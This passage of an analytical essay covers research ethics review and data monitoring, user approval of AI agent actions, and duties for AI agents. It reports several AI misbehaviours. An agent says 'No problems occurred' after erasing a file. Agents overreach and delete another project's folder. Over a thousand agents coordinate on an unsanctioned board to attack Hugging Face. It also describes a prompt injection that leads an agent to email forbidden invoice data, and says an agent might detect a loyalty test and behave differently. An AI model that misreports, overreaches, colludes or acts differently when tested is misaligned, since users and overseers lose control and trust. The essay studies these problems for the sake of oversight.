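Companies can also invent terms that no list covers. Bar-Gill and Bubb, in *Credit Card Pricing*, explain that if card companies profit from charges customers don't notice, they would be expected to respond to the CARD Act by raising similar charges that it doesn't regulate. Card companies don't seem to have managed this quickly, because Agarwal and colleagues found that banks' total income from borrowers with low credit scores fell by at least as much as the fees did. But the possibility is a good reason to keep a general test of fairness alongside the list, as the European directive does.

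Lists of what consent can't authorise are least useful when the danger lies in a particular expert's proposal. A legislator can ban negligence waivers in every hospital but can't say in advance which new drug trials will be too dangerous, so someone has to read the plan for each trial.

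## Who should review a proposal before the individual is asked?

In many countries, a research ethics committee must approve a study's plan before researchers can invite anyone to join. In American law, this committee is an institutional review board, or IRB. Legislators gave committees this power after several scandals in which consent had been missing, uninformed or irrelevant.

### Why consent was not enough

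In 1966 Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, described 22 troubling studies in *Ethics and Clinical Research*. In one, doctors gave placebos to 109 servicemen with streptococcal infections, although they knew penicillin could usually prevent rheumatic fever. In another, researchers injected live cancer cells into 22 hospital patients after telling them only that they would receive "some cells". A third team deliberately gave hepatitis to children in an institution for the mentally disabled. The parents had agreed, but Beecher found no sign that anyone had told them about the dangers.

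Beecher thought patients trusted their doctors so much that they would agree to almost anything. He still wanted researchers to seek consent, but he considered a conscientious investigator the better safeguard. That seems optimistic, because many of the studies he described came from leading medical schools.

The Tuskegee study was worse. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began observing about 400 Black men in Alabama who had syphilis, along with about 200 who didn't. It told the men they were getting treatment for "bad blood". The researchers wanted to see what untreated syphilis did, and they withheld penicillin even after it became the standard treatment in the 1940s. A panel of doctors reviewed the study in 1969 and let it continue. It ended only in 1972, after a journalist exposed it.

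Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which required institutions that wanted federal money for research on people to set up review boards. It also created a national commission, which published the Belmont Report five years later. *Human subjects protection issues in QUERI implementation research* lists the report's three principles as respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Informed consent comes mainly from respect for persons. Beneficence requires that a study's likely benefits justify its risks, and justice concerns who bears those risks and who gains. Even if the men in Tuskegee had known everything and agreed, it would still have been wrong to watch them die of a treatable disease.

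### What the committee decides

Most federal agencies that fund research follow a shared set of regulations called the Common Rule. A committee needs at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other connection to the institution. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Criteria for IRB approval of research* (2020) sets out what they must find before approving a study. The main requirements are these:

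- The researchers have minimised the risks by using a sound design and, where possible, procedures that patients are having anyway. If arthritis patients already need an X-ray, the study should use it instead of ordering another.
- The remaining risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge. The committee counts only what the research adds, so the risk of an operation that patients would have had anyway doesn't count against the study.
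- The researchers select participants fairly. They shouldn't recruit prisoners or poor patients just because they are easy to find.
- The researchers will seek consent from each participant, or from someone who can legally decide for them, and document it.

The committee must also consider privacy and, where appropriate, how the researchers will monitor safety. The first requirement covers something volunteers can hardly check for themselves. If a trial has too few participants to answer its question, they all take a risk for nothing, and even a perfect explanation of the drug's side effects wouldn't reveal the problem.

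### Refusing a study that volunteers would join

Suppose a company offers healthy people $20,000 to join a trial of a drug that gives one user in fifty permanent kidney damage. A laboratory test could answer the same question. Some people would volunteer, and a few might understand the risk perfectly, but the review board must still reject the trial. UC Davis' *Risks and Benefits of Research* states that a board "cannot approve" research whose risks are unreasonable in relation to its benefits. University officials can't overrule a refusal.

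This looks paternalistic, since the same people are free to climb mountains or take dangerous jobs. Franklin Miller and Alan Wertheimer, in *Facing Up to Paternalism in Research Ethics* (2007), accept the label and defend the practice. Many volunteers misjudge what they are agreeing to, and researchers can't easily tell which ones. The Leipzig anaesthetists, for example, couldn't tell which patients had understood them. A limit on everyone protects the volunteers who are confused, though it also restricts those who understand.

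Alex John London defended review on different grounds in a 2012 article. People pay for research through their taxes, join studies and later take the drugs, mostly without being able to check the work. Review gives all of them some assurance that researchers aren't exploiting anyone. Spector-Bagdady and London similarly point out that a hospital's standards for a sterile operating room don't depend on what each patient would accept.

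Both defences allow committees to approve some dangerous studies. In 2021 a British committee approved a trial that deliberately infected healthy young volunteers with the virus that causes Covid. The volunteers got no medical benefit, so a committee that considered only their medical interests would have had to refuse. But the risk at their age was low and the knowledge was potentially valuable.

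### When the committee can waive consent

Researchers might want to use 200,000 hospital records from the 1990s to find out whether a heart drug made people fall more often. Many of the patients will have died or moved. If the researchers used only the records of people they could reach, they would miss many of the sickest patients and could get the wrong answer.

Under the Common Rule, a committee can waive consent for such a study if it finds that:

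1. The study adds no more than minimal risk, meaning roughly the risks of daily life or a routine examination.
2. The researchers couldn't practicably do the study without the waiver.
3. If they need identifiable information or samples, they couldn't practicably use anonymous ones instead.
4. The waiver won't harm the participants' rights or welfare.
5. The researchers will tell participants about the study afterwards, where appropriate.

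The FDA's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023) extended this kind of waiver to the trials the agency regulates. Ropes & Gray's *Inching Toward Harmonization* (2024) notes that the agency added the third condition to match the Common Rule. The committee's judgement and its limits on risk replace the participant's decision. This is a reasonable exchange for old records, where the main danger is a breach of confidentiality, as long as the committee reads "practicably" strictly and doesn't grant a waiver just because getting consent would be inconvenient.

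Emergency research is harder to justify, because the risks can be large. An unconscious patient who is bleeding to death can't consent to a trial, and doctors may have no time to find a relative. Since 1996, American rules have allowed some trials without consent if existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory and the new one might help the patient directly. The researchers must consult the local community, publicise the trial before it starts and after it ends, and set up independent monitoring.

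In the mid-2000s a company used these rules to test PolyHeme, a blood substitute, on injured patients. Residents could opt out by wearing a bracelet. More patients died in the PolyHeme group than in the comparison group, though the difference could have been due to chance. Only people who had heard of the trial could opt out this way, so the bracelet was a poor substitute for asking each patient.

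### Watching the results after people join

Even a perfect review can't predict what a trial will find. A data monitoring board is a group of independent doctors and statisticians who look at the results while the trial is running. They can see which treatment each patient is getting, even if the patients and their doctors can't, and they may recommend stopping the trial early.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that doctors already gave to many heart attack patients to suppress irregular heartbeats. In 1989 the trial stopped using two of the drugs after 56 of the 730 patients taking them died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. No consent form could have mentioned this danger, because nobody knew about it when the patients signed.

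Boards must also avoid stopping a trial too soon. If a drug does nothing, a single test at the usual 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding an effect. Testing the data five times as they accumulate raises the chance of at least one such error to about 14 per cent. Boards therefore often demand much stronger evidence in early tests. Under one common method with five tests, the first result must be so extreme that chance would produce it only about five times in a million. By the last test, a result that chance would produce about four times in a hundred is enough. Boards may accept weaker evidence to stop when the drug seems to be doing harm.

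Not every study has an independent safety-monitoring board. The company running a trial often chooses and pays the board's members, who can usually only advise the company. *NIH proposes one safety-monitoring standard for all its clinical research* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports a draft policy that would require a safety-monitoring plan for all clinical research the National Institutes of Health supports. The study's risk would determine whether the monitoring had to be independent.

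### How well do committees perform?

Review boards often disagree about the same study. In an extreme case, described in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation* (2006), Green and colleagues sent one observational study to review boards for 43 clinics that treated American veterans. One board exempted it from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took between 52 and 798 days. Reasonable people can disagree about risk, but the exemption and the rejection can't both have been right. *Burdens on Research Imposed by Institutional Review Boards*, a 2011 review, also found that boards sometimes asked for conflicting changes to identical plans.

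Review panels may also spend their time on the wrong things. Charles Lidz, who helped identify therapeutic misconception, and his colleagues documented 104 reviews by 20 panels at ten large medical institutions. According to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, the panels asked for changes to the consent document in 88 per cent of cases. But half the reviews did not compare the study's risks with its benefits. Where the risk was more than minimal, 21 per cent did not address ways to reduce it. Members may have considered these questions beforehand and seen no need to discuss them. Still, the results are a problem for Sreenivasan's argument that participants need to understand less once a committee has weighed the risks for them.

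Attention to consent forms doesn't necessarily make them readable. In *Readability Standards for Informed-Consent Forms as Compared with Actual Readability*, Paasche-Orlow, Taylor and Brancati (2003) examined the sample text that review boards at 114 American medical schools gave to researchers. Sixty-one of the schools specified a reading level, most often eighth grade (about age 13). Only 8 per cent of those schools met their own standard, and on average their text was 2.8 grades too hard. Across all 114 schools, the text required an average reading level of grade 10.6, while almost half of American adults read at or below the eighth-grade level.

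The subject didn't require such difficult language. One school told participants, "You don't have to be in this research study," while another used college-level prose about discontinuing participation without penalty. The real gap was probably larger than 2.8 grades, because the software never scored a text above grade 12. However, researchers may have simplified the samples before using them, and a formula based on syllable counts and sentence lengths doesn't measure whether an explanation makes sense.

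*Readability of Consent Form Templates* (Paasche-Orlow, Brancati and colleagues, 2013) repeated the survey at 106 schools, where the average had fallen only to 9.8. Schools that the federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) had investigated did better in both surveys. In the first survey, the association was stronger when the oversight began before the school posted its text, which makes it more plausible that the oversight helped.

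Regulators have also tried to improve the forms themselves. The revised Common Rule requires consent information to begin with a short presentation of the "key information" that would help someone decide whether to join a study. Clinical Leader (2024) reports that the FDA proposed the same wording for its own rules, and that the FDA and OHRP issued joint draft guidance. In July 2026, OHRP's *Key Information and Facilitating Understanding in Informed Consent* still listed that guidance as a draft, and the FDA does not appear to have made its proposal final. Studies under the Common Rule must already follow the requirement, but a privately funded drug trial may be subject only to the FDA's older rules.

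A summary at the front seems sensible, as long as it doesn't replace the details. In Emanuel and colleagues' experiment, people who read a three-page form understood less than people who read a clear fourteen-page one.

### Does review protect anyone?

Researchers know much more about how ethics committees work than about whether they prevent harm. Abbott and Grady (2011) described *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* as the first systematic review of studies of American review boards. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) found 198 studies from around the world. About three-quarters examined administrative processes, such as how long approval took or how much paper it used. Only seven studied research participants, and none of the 198 reported a controlled trial of ethics review.

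Government inspectors haven't filled the gap. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, counted about 2,300 American boards run by about 1,800 organisations. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) aimed to make three or four routine inspections a year, and the FDA averaged 133. At that rate, inspecting every organisation once would take about thirteen years. The inspectors check whether boards follow the regulations, and neither agency had assessed how well the boards protect people.

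The auditors also noted the growth of independent boards, which aren't part of the institutions that sponsor or conduct the research. Their share of the drug research that the FDA oversees rose from 25 per cent in 2012 to 48 per cent in 2021. Members of these boards aren't reviewing their colleagues' projects, but the board may want to keep a paying customer. The FDA later found that independent boards handled about half of the research it regulated but made up less than 5 per cent of the boards it selected for inspection. It now plans to inspect each one at least every five years. In May 2026 GAO still listed all four of its recommendations as open, including one to find ways to measure whether boards protect people.

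### Schneider's case against review

Carl Schneider, who co-wrote Ben-Shahar's critique of mandated disclosure, argues in *The Censor's Hand* (2015) that ethics review does more harm than good. He thinks research rarely causes serious injury, while review delays or prevents studies that could save many lives. He also objects that review boards apply vague standards, often give little explanation, don't have to follow their earlier decisions and usually offer no real appeal. He would rely more on ordinary negligence law and on the other institutions that already supervise doctors and researchers.

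One of his examples is a project in Michigan, where intensive care units used a checklist to prevent infections from catheters. The checklist consisted of precautions that doctors should have been taking anyway, such as washing their hands. Infections fell by up to two-thirds. OHRP then decided that the project had needed fuller ethics review, and the researchers stopped collecting data until the office relented in 2008.

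Delaying a trial can lead to many deaths. If a new treatment would save 4,000 lives a year, holding up its trial for three months means 1,000 more deaths. But most new treatments are not much better than the old ones. If only one such trial in ten succeeds, the expected loss from review is 100 lives per trial, assuming review alone caused the delay. Mondaq's *HHS Launches Operation TrialBlazer To Advance US Clinical Research Leadership* (2026), about a federal drive to speed up trials, says that ethics approval, contract negotiations and other requirements can together add 13 months. It doesn't say how much of that is due to ethics review. The 2011 review of burdens concluded that the burden was real but the evidence was too limited to estimate its size.

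Defenders of review reply that research may be fairly safe because researchers know a committee will read their plans. They add that lawsuits come only after an injury, and only if the victims know what happened. The men in the Tuskegee study had little chance to sue over an experiment they didn't know they were in. This is a strong reply to Schneider's preference for ordinary law, though reviewers can share the researchers' assumptions, as with the panel that let the study continue in 1969.

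Reviewers can also miss the same facts as the researchers. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, died after inhaling a drug in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. Neither the investigator nor the review board had found reports from the 1950s linking the drug to lung damage. Schneider could cite her death as evidence that review doesn't work, though defenders of review could see it as a reason to review more carefully.

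Some reforms don't depend on settling this dispute. The 2011 review found that having several local boards examine the same multicentre study was likely to be burdensome, and the National Institutes of Health has since required a single board for most such studies it funds in the United States. Committees could also stop rewriting consent forms line by line and spend more time on risk and design, which participants are less able to judge.

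Regulators could randomly assign some low-risk studies to full review and others to a lighter check, then compare the delays, the changes reviewers asked for and any complaints from participants. That would give a much better estimate of the burdens of review. It would reveal less about how many serious injuries review prevents, because such injuries are rare in low-risk research and nobody could responsibly skip the review of a dangerous trial to find out.

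## Do people understand what they approve when an AI agent asks?

An ethics committee reads the plan for a whole study before researchers invite anyone to join, whereas an AI agent usually asks its user about one step at a time. The agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that do things such as read a file, send an email or pay a bill. Before some of these calls, the software pauses and asks the user to allow or deny it.

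What the user sees depends on the kind of step:

- A coding agent shows the command it wants to run. In an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, by Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), a user asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to replace one word in a file. The request displayed a script that checked that the file existed, made the replacement and then searched the file. The only effect was to change one word, but the user had to work that out from the code.
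- An agent that sends email may show the name of the email tool and offer "Allow" or "Always Allow". In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) point out that "Always Allow" covers every later email, to any recipient and with any attachment.
- An agent that makes a purchase may show the item and price in plain words, such as a $25 airport lounge pass. The user still has to remember whether she asked for one.

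Requests like these describe the next step, but often leave out what it will change and how it combines with earlier steps.

### Noticing and reading

Users can't judge an action if the agent never asks them about it. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Anthropic's chatbot Claude had a "Needs approval" setting, but the software sometimes approved actions itself under that setting without telling the user, and in one test it created an email draft this way. A draft does little harm, but a user who chose that setting would reasonably expect to be asked. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controlled a remote browser, had no permission settings that they could find, and it opened Gmail freely.

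These products change quickly, and outsiders can't inspect how they make such decisions. But in mid-2026 their users mostly had to choose between frequent approval requests and automatic review that they could barely see or control.

When a request appears, people seem more likely to read it than they are to read a contract. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skimmed them and 20.6 per cent said they approved them by default, with some people in more than one group. By comparison, only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened a software licence.

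Requests are much shorter than licences, which must help. But the licence figure comes from browsing records, while the practitioners described their own habits. People who volunteer for a survey about permissions may also care about them more than most. In Li and colleagues' smaller study, only 3 of 16 participants said they read requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. Repeated requests also tire people, and a third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful over time.

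### Commands that hide their effects

Someone who reads every word of a request may still not know what approving it will do. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine to a programmer, but it runs whatever code the file contains. Zhong and colleagues give another example of an ordinary command, one that builds a program. If one of the program's outside components is malicious, the build could secretly copy the user's login key and change her settings, but the request would look exactly like one for a safe build. The user is in a similar position to a patient who agrees to "a blood test" without realising that it will show whether she has HIV.

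Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, or of flaws that could let them do so. In 31 of the reports, uninformative approval requests contributed to the problem. In 80, which may include some of those 31, users had let the agent act without asking. These figures don't show how often requests mislead people, because few users post about an approval that went well. An AI agent also did much of the sorting, though the researchers checked its work.

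The agent's own account may not help. In one report, an agent stated "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file.

Even so, 73.0 per cent of practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey said they fully understood what agents did, although 62.6 per cent sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed. Nobody tested their understanding. The interviews suggest that some of this confidence covers only the results people can see. One interviewee said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me". Another approved an action, and the agent did something they hadn't expected. The self-ratings are weak evidence of comprehension, since some patients also felt well informed but couldn't name a trial's main risk.

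Asking users about effects may be better than asking them about commands. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a system that lets a command run but holds back its changes to the user's files. The user can then see which files would change and decide whether to keep the changes. In eight of 11 tests with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage themselves. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user to accept or reject them. Holding back changes can't undo the leak of a password, so the system also asks before an agent opens sensitive files.

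These tests measured what the software did. People might still review a long list of changed files as carelessly as they review commands, but the list would at least contain the facts they need.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Sometimes even an accurate description of an action's immediate effect isn't enough. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. The request goes wrong like this:

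1. The agent reads a supplier's note that contains hidden malicious instructions.
2. Following them, it copies individual invoice entries into a file called report.csv.
3. It asks the user for permission to email report.csv to the auditor.

The user has allowed the agent to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. The action is forbidden only because of what the agent put in the file in the previous step.

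Most of the older disclosures did not pose this difficulty. A borrower who overlooked a balloon payment could have found it by reading the mortgage form more carefully, but the user here could not learn from the email request that it broke her rule, however often she read it. She could open the attachment, but that would help less if the agent had already combined or rewritten the data across several files.

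Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better request would help. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and showed each person one of four displays. Everyone judged 12 requests, six of which broke the user's stated restrictions.

| What the request showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 seconds |
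| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 seconds |

The last display summarized the relevant history in a short statement. For the invoices, the statement read that the attachment had come from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. It didn't indicate whether this broke the rule, but people could open the records behind it.

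Giving people more information accounted for most of the improvement. The log display and the consequence display contained the same facts, so comparing them shows the effect of arranging those facts around the consequence. After adjustment, the share of forbidden requests that people approved was 7.9 percentage points lower with the consequence display than with the log, but the 95 per cent credible interval ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The gain in comprehension was also uncertain. Arranging the facts this way looks promising, but with only 20 people per display, the experiment can't establish that it works better than a log.

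The display also did not help in the hardest cases, where a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these forbidden requests with either display. A single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

The short description didn't include the restrictions. A real user would have written them herself and might remember them, so displaying them may help less in practice than it did in the experiment.

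Whether the consequence display is worth using also depends on how many requests are forbidden. Suppose only 10 of every 1,000 were, instead of half. At the rates in the table, replacing the short description with the consequence display would stop about three more forbidden actions but also block about 58 more legitimate ones. That would be worthwhile if the forbidden actions leaked payroll records, but not if they sent unwanted calendar invitations. People might also pay less attention if they almost never saw a forbidden request.

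A person or program also has to work out the consequence correctly. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces where each file came from, and in a separate test it identified 107 of 120 violations. A user who trusts its summaries could miss some of the other 13 because nothing on the screen would look wrong.

### Clear requests that people approve anyway

Plain language doesn't solve the whole problem. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and banking. The assistant proposed 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the tasks and 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond anything the user had asked for. The action descriptions used everyday words and included the amount, recipient or data involved.

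The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they saw, or 40.3 per cent. Thirty of those approvals were for a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, and excluding the call lowers the share to 32.4 per cent. About a third of the group let the assistant buy a lounge pass, read private messages or permanently delete an old work timesheet, and a fifth let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

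Not all of these approvals were mistakes. Someone may understand that the assistant is asking to call the airport and be glad of the help. In this experiment, overreach means any request outside the task, even one the user would welcome. Nobody's money or messages were at stake, so some participants may also have approved things they would refuse in real life. Still, the results show that a person can read a clear request without using it to keep the agent to its task. Investors in the mutual fund experiment were likewise shown the sales charges but didn't apply them to their own investment.

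For another group, a language model decided which actions needed human approval. It referred all seven overreaching actions and only three of the necessary ones. Participants still approved 46.1 per cent of the overreaching actions. The model gave no reasons for its referrals, and the requests included no recommendation.

### Setting limits in advance

A third group in Yan's experiment set standing rules before the day began. For spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, each person chose whether the assistant could act freely, had to ask first or could not act at all. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later. They approved 66.8 per cent of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The share of overreaching actions this group blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than among people who decided on each action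 separately (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1).

Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, but later recruited extra participants only for the group with rules. The result was similar without them. Yan's data don't show why the group approved so much. Participants received 56 requests for things they had earlier said the assistant should never do, and they approved 24 of them, so some people did change their minds. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, which evidently didn't depend on how much overreach they stopped.

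The four categories may have been too broad for people to commit themselves. Someone who wants an airport taxi but no lounge pass can't express that with a single rule about spending. Li and colleagues tested narrower choices. When an agent was about to search for a file, for example, their software, ConLeash, could offer to allow searches only in the current project's folder. It would ask again if the agent tried to search elsewhere.

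Sixteen people tried both ConLeash and an ordinary dialog with "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". They chose a lasting but limited permission in 46.3 per cent of decisions with ConLeash, and the unlimited "Always Allow" in 13.3 per cent with the ordinary dialog. So people seem willing to grant lasting permission when they can see its limits.

Li and colleagues replayed 50 recorded work sessions and counted 291 actions that went beyond what the user had earlier approved. In one session, an agent working on one project deleted a folder belonging to another. An earlier "Always Allow" would have let all 291 actions through, while ConLeash detected 278 of them. However, the researchers decided where each permission should have ended, and a user might have set some of those limits differently.

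Participants also rated ConLeash higher for informed consent, with a median of 5 out of 5 compared with 4 for the ordinary dialog. These ratings measure how informed they felt. A person who limits an agent to one folder may feel informed even though she has forgotten that the folder contains her tax return.

### What a specialist could have caught

Hossain and Yan could score people's decisions because they already knew which requests broke the rules. A specialist could have caught many of the hidden problems. An engineer could read the code in setup.py, and an accountant could open report.csv and see the invoice entries. These approvals failed because people lacked information, time or attention, and better displays or a second reviewer might supply some of what they lacked.

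Technical knowledge isn't enough to understand what an agent is doing if the software keeps no usable record. Salerno and colleagues interviewed people who worked in software, and one of them couldn't tell what instructions an agent's helper agents were following. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, found that only 20 per cent logged or audited their agents' actions. It recommends previews of what an action will change, and records that developers can check as easily as changes to code. It also proposes, as a hypothesis for later research, that when supervision is demanding, it leads developers to approve code they don't fully understand.

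Previews and records work only if somebody can interpret them. None of the experiments included a request too difficult for even the best human expert to judge.

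## Which protections would still work if an AI system knew more than any human expert?

An AI agent might one day make a request that no human expert could judge, even about something as ordinary as a family's savings. Suppose Joan and her husband have $400,000 across retirement accounts, college funds and cash, most of it in low-fee index funds. Their agent proposes replacing the funds with a changing mix of about 60 investments. It forecasts similar growth but says the chance of losing more than a quarter of the money in any one year will fall from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. Joan has to answer the agent's request, but she can't follow its method.

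Lawmakers designed nearly all the protections in medicine, finance and consumer law for proposals that some human expert can check. An AI system's investment method might be complicated but ordinary, so that an investment specialist could check it in two weeks. It might instead depend on patterns in the economy that no specialist could grasp, however long she studied them.

### Explaining the plan

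A better explanation helps people only if somebody who knows the facts can correct it. If specialists can check Joan's plan, an AI agent could explain it better than many human advisers. It could use her own accounts as examples, answer the same question five times without getting impatient, and ask her what would happen if her husband lost his job next year. A human adviser could do this too, but would have to charge for the time. Specialists could read a sample of the agent's conversations to see whether it leaves out important risks.

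If nobody can check the agent's method, it can explain its choices just as patiently, but good answers from Joan would show only that she remembers what it told her. Its explanation might be a simple story that has little to do with why it chose those investments, and hearing it would make her more confident without giving her a better reason to be.

Some facts about the plan don't depend on the agent's reasoning. Joan or an accountant can read the contracts to find out what the plan costs, who profits, how quickly she can withdraw her money and whether any investment could lose more than she put in. She could then understand much of what she is agreeing to without knowing why the plan should work.

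### Putting an expert in between

A doctor is a useful intermediary if she understands the drug, knows the patient, is independent of the manufacturer and exercises judgement. A financial planner could do the same job for Joan if people can check the method. But at $200 an hour, two weeks of a specialist's time would cost about $16,000, or 4 per cent of the family's savings.

If nobody can follow the method, the planner can still be independent and know that Joan may soon have to pay for her mother's care, but the planner can't tell whether the method is sound. Her approval could do harm, because Joan would reasonably assume that someone had checked the method. The planner should vouch only for what she has examined, such as the fees and how much cash the family keeps.

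Another AI system could review the plan instead. This would help most if it found mistakes that people could confirm, such as a wrong assumption about tax. If it only reported that the plan was sound, Joan would have to trust two systems instead of one, and both might miss the same mistakes.

AI reviewers might also not be independent. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), investigators found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had carried out the attack. This is a good reason to test whether supposedly separate AI systems are independent. It doesn't show that an AI reviewer would collude, because none of the agents was reviewing another's work.

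### Duties on the companies behind the agent

Human advisers owe their clients duties of loyalty and care, and several proposals would extend these duties to AI agents. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argues that disclosing an agent's conflicts of interest is not enough, because the user may never see the options the agent rejected and may have let it act without asking. One of its examples is Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy from other companies' websites. Amazon doesn't tell users how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives.

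One proposal is for Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop and deploy AI agents. The software itself can't usefully owe the duty, because it isn't a legal person and has no money to pay damages.

Senator Mark Warner's draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, released in June, would let people use agents of their choice on large online platforms and would require the agents' providers to register with the Federal Trade Commission.

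| | HAI brief | AI AGENT Act (June draft) |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the duties | Developers and deployers | The agent, with its provider responsible for reasonable safeguards and for patterns of violations |
| Where they apply | High-stakes consumer uses, starting with sectors such as health care and finance | Platforms with more than 50 million US customers |
| Conflicts of interest | Disclose them, and don't steer users in ways that materially harm their interests | Don't benefit the agent at the user's expense |
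| Using the user's data for advertising | Only with informed consent | Never |
| Approval of particular actions | Required for certain high-stakes actions | Required before the agent passes its authority to another company or its AI system |

Joan could agree to let the developer use her financial records for advertising under the HAI brief, but not under Warner's draft, which doesn't allow a contract or "any form of user consent" to waive the agent's duties. The draft seems better on this point, since a request to use her data could easily become one more box she ticks without reading.

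The HAI brief criticises disclosure but also relies on it, and on approval, in places. Telling Joan that a fund pays the agent's developer might make her sceptical, but clients in Cain and colleagues' experiments didn't discount biased advice enough. Asking her to approve the whole restructuring because the stakes are high doesn't help her judge it either.

Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July as S. 5051, and it is before the Senate Commerce Committee, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. It looks unlikely to pass this year. In a September interview with Reuters, *'I'm not a doomer'*, Warner said a set of safety protocols was the only thing Congress could get done in the short term.

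The bill also doesn't settle who would bear the loss if Joan's agent misread an instruction or went beyond it. Warner has separately asked the Treasury how existing law allocates such losses in financial services, according to Biometric Update's *US Senator’s draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*.

### Is an AI agent like a human agent?

Genasci Smith and colleagues use the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, as a template. They doubt courts would apply it to developers without a new statute, because the law treats software as a tool of its user and expects a principal to control her agent directly.

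*Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) traces this idea to Jack Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain, who proposed that online platforms should owe their users duties like those of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that a company can't easily be loyal to its users if its shareholders profit from exploiting them. The HAI brief replies that health care and finance already manage such conflicts. They don't always manage them well, as the sales of expensive annuities show.

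In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt accepts that agency law identifies the right problems, including loyalty and unequal information. But he doubts that the usual solutions of rewarding, monitoring and punishing agents will work on software that acts very fast and makes decisions people can't interpret.

Senator Josh Hawley would drop the analogy and treat AI agents as products when deciding who is responsible for harm, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. His bill concerns hacking, but the same approach could spare Joan from having to prove disloyalty. She would still have to show that the agent was defective, which is difficult if nobody knows how a good one would have invested her money.

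Whichever analogy lawmakers choose, the duty works only if someone can recognise a breach. Breaches may be easier to recognise in AI agents than in people. A regulator could give an agent Joan's finances 1,000 times, then repeat the test, changing only which fund pays the agent's developer. If the agent chose a fund 300 times when the fund paid nothing and 700 times when it paid a commission, the commission would clearly be affecting the advice. Mullainathan and colleagues couldn't test human advisers this precisely.

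Regulators wouldn't need to understand the agent's method to run this test, so it could still work on an agent that knew more than any expert. But such an agent might recognise the test and behave differently, and the test finds only the biases that regulators think to look for. Goodman thinks that keeping agents faithful, and verifying that they have stayed faithful, is a very hard technical problem.

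A duty of care is harder to preserve than a duty of loyalty. Warner's draft requires the care and skill of "an ordinarily prudent person" in a similar position. If no person could evaluate Joan's plan, a court couldn't judge it by what a prudent person would have done. The court could look at the results, but a good plan can lose money and a reckless one can do well for years.

### What does Joan want?

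When a duty replaces consent, somebody has to decide what is in the principal's interests. Suppose Joan tells her agent to put $100,000 into her brother's failing restaurant. Warner's draft forbids the agent to act against her directions or to manage her accounts in a way that will cause "any reasonably foreseeable harm", and she can't waive either rule. The agent may therefore be unable to follow her instruction lawfully, unless courts decide that a loss she knowingly accepts isn't "harm", a word the draft doesn't define.

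An agent built for intent alignment would warn Joan about the restaurant and then do as she asked. The rule against harm moves the agent closer to value alignment, because the agent has to act on a view of what is good for her that she may not share. European suitability rules allow for both approaches by letting clients place an order that their adviser wouldn't recommend, and a law on AI agents could do the same.

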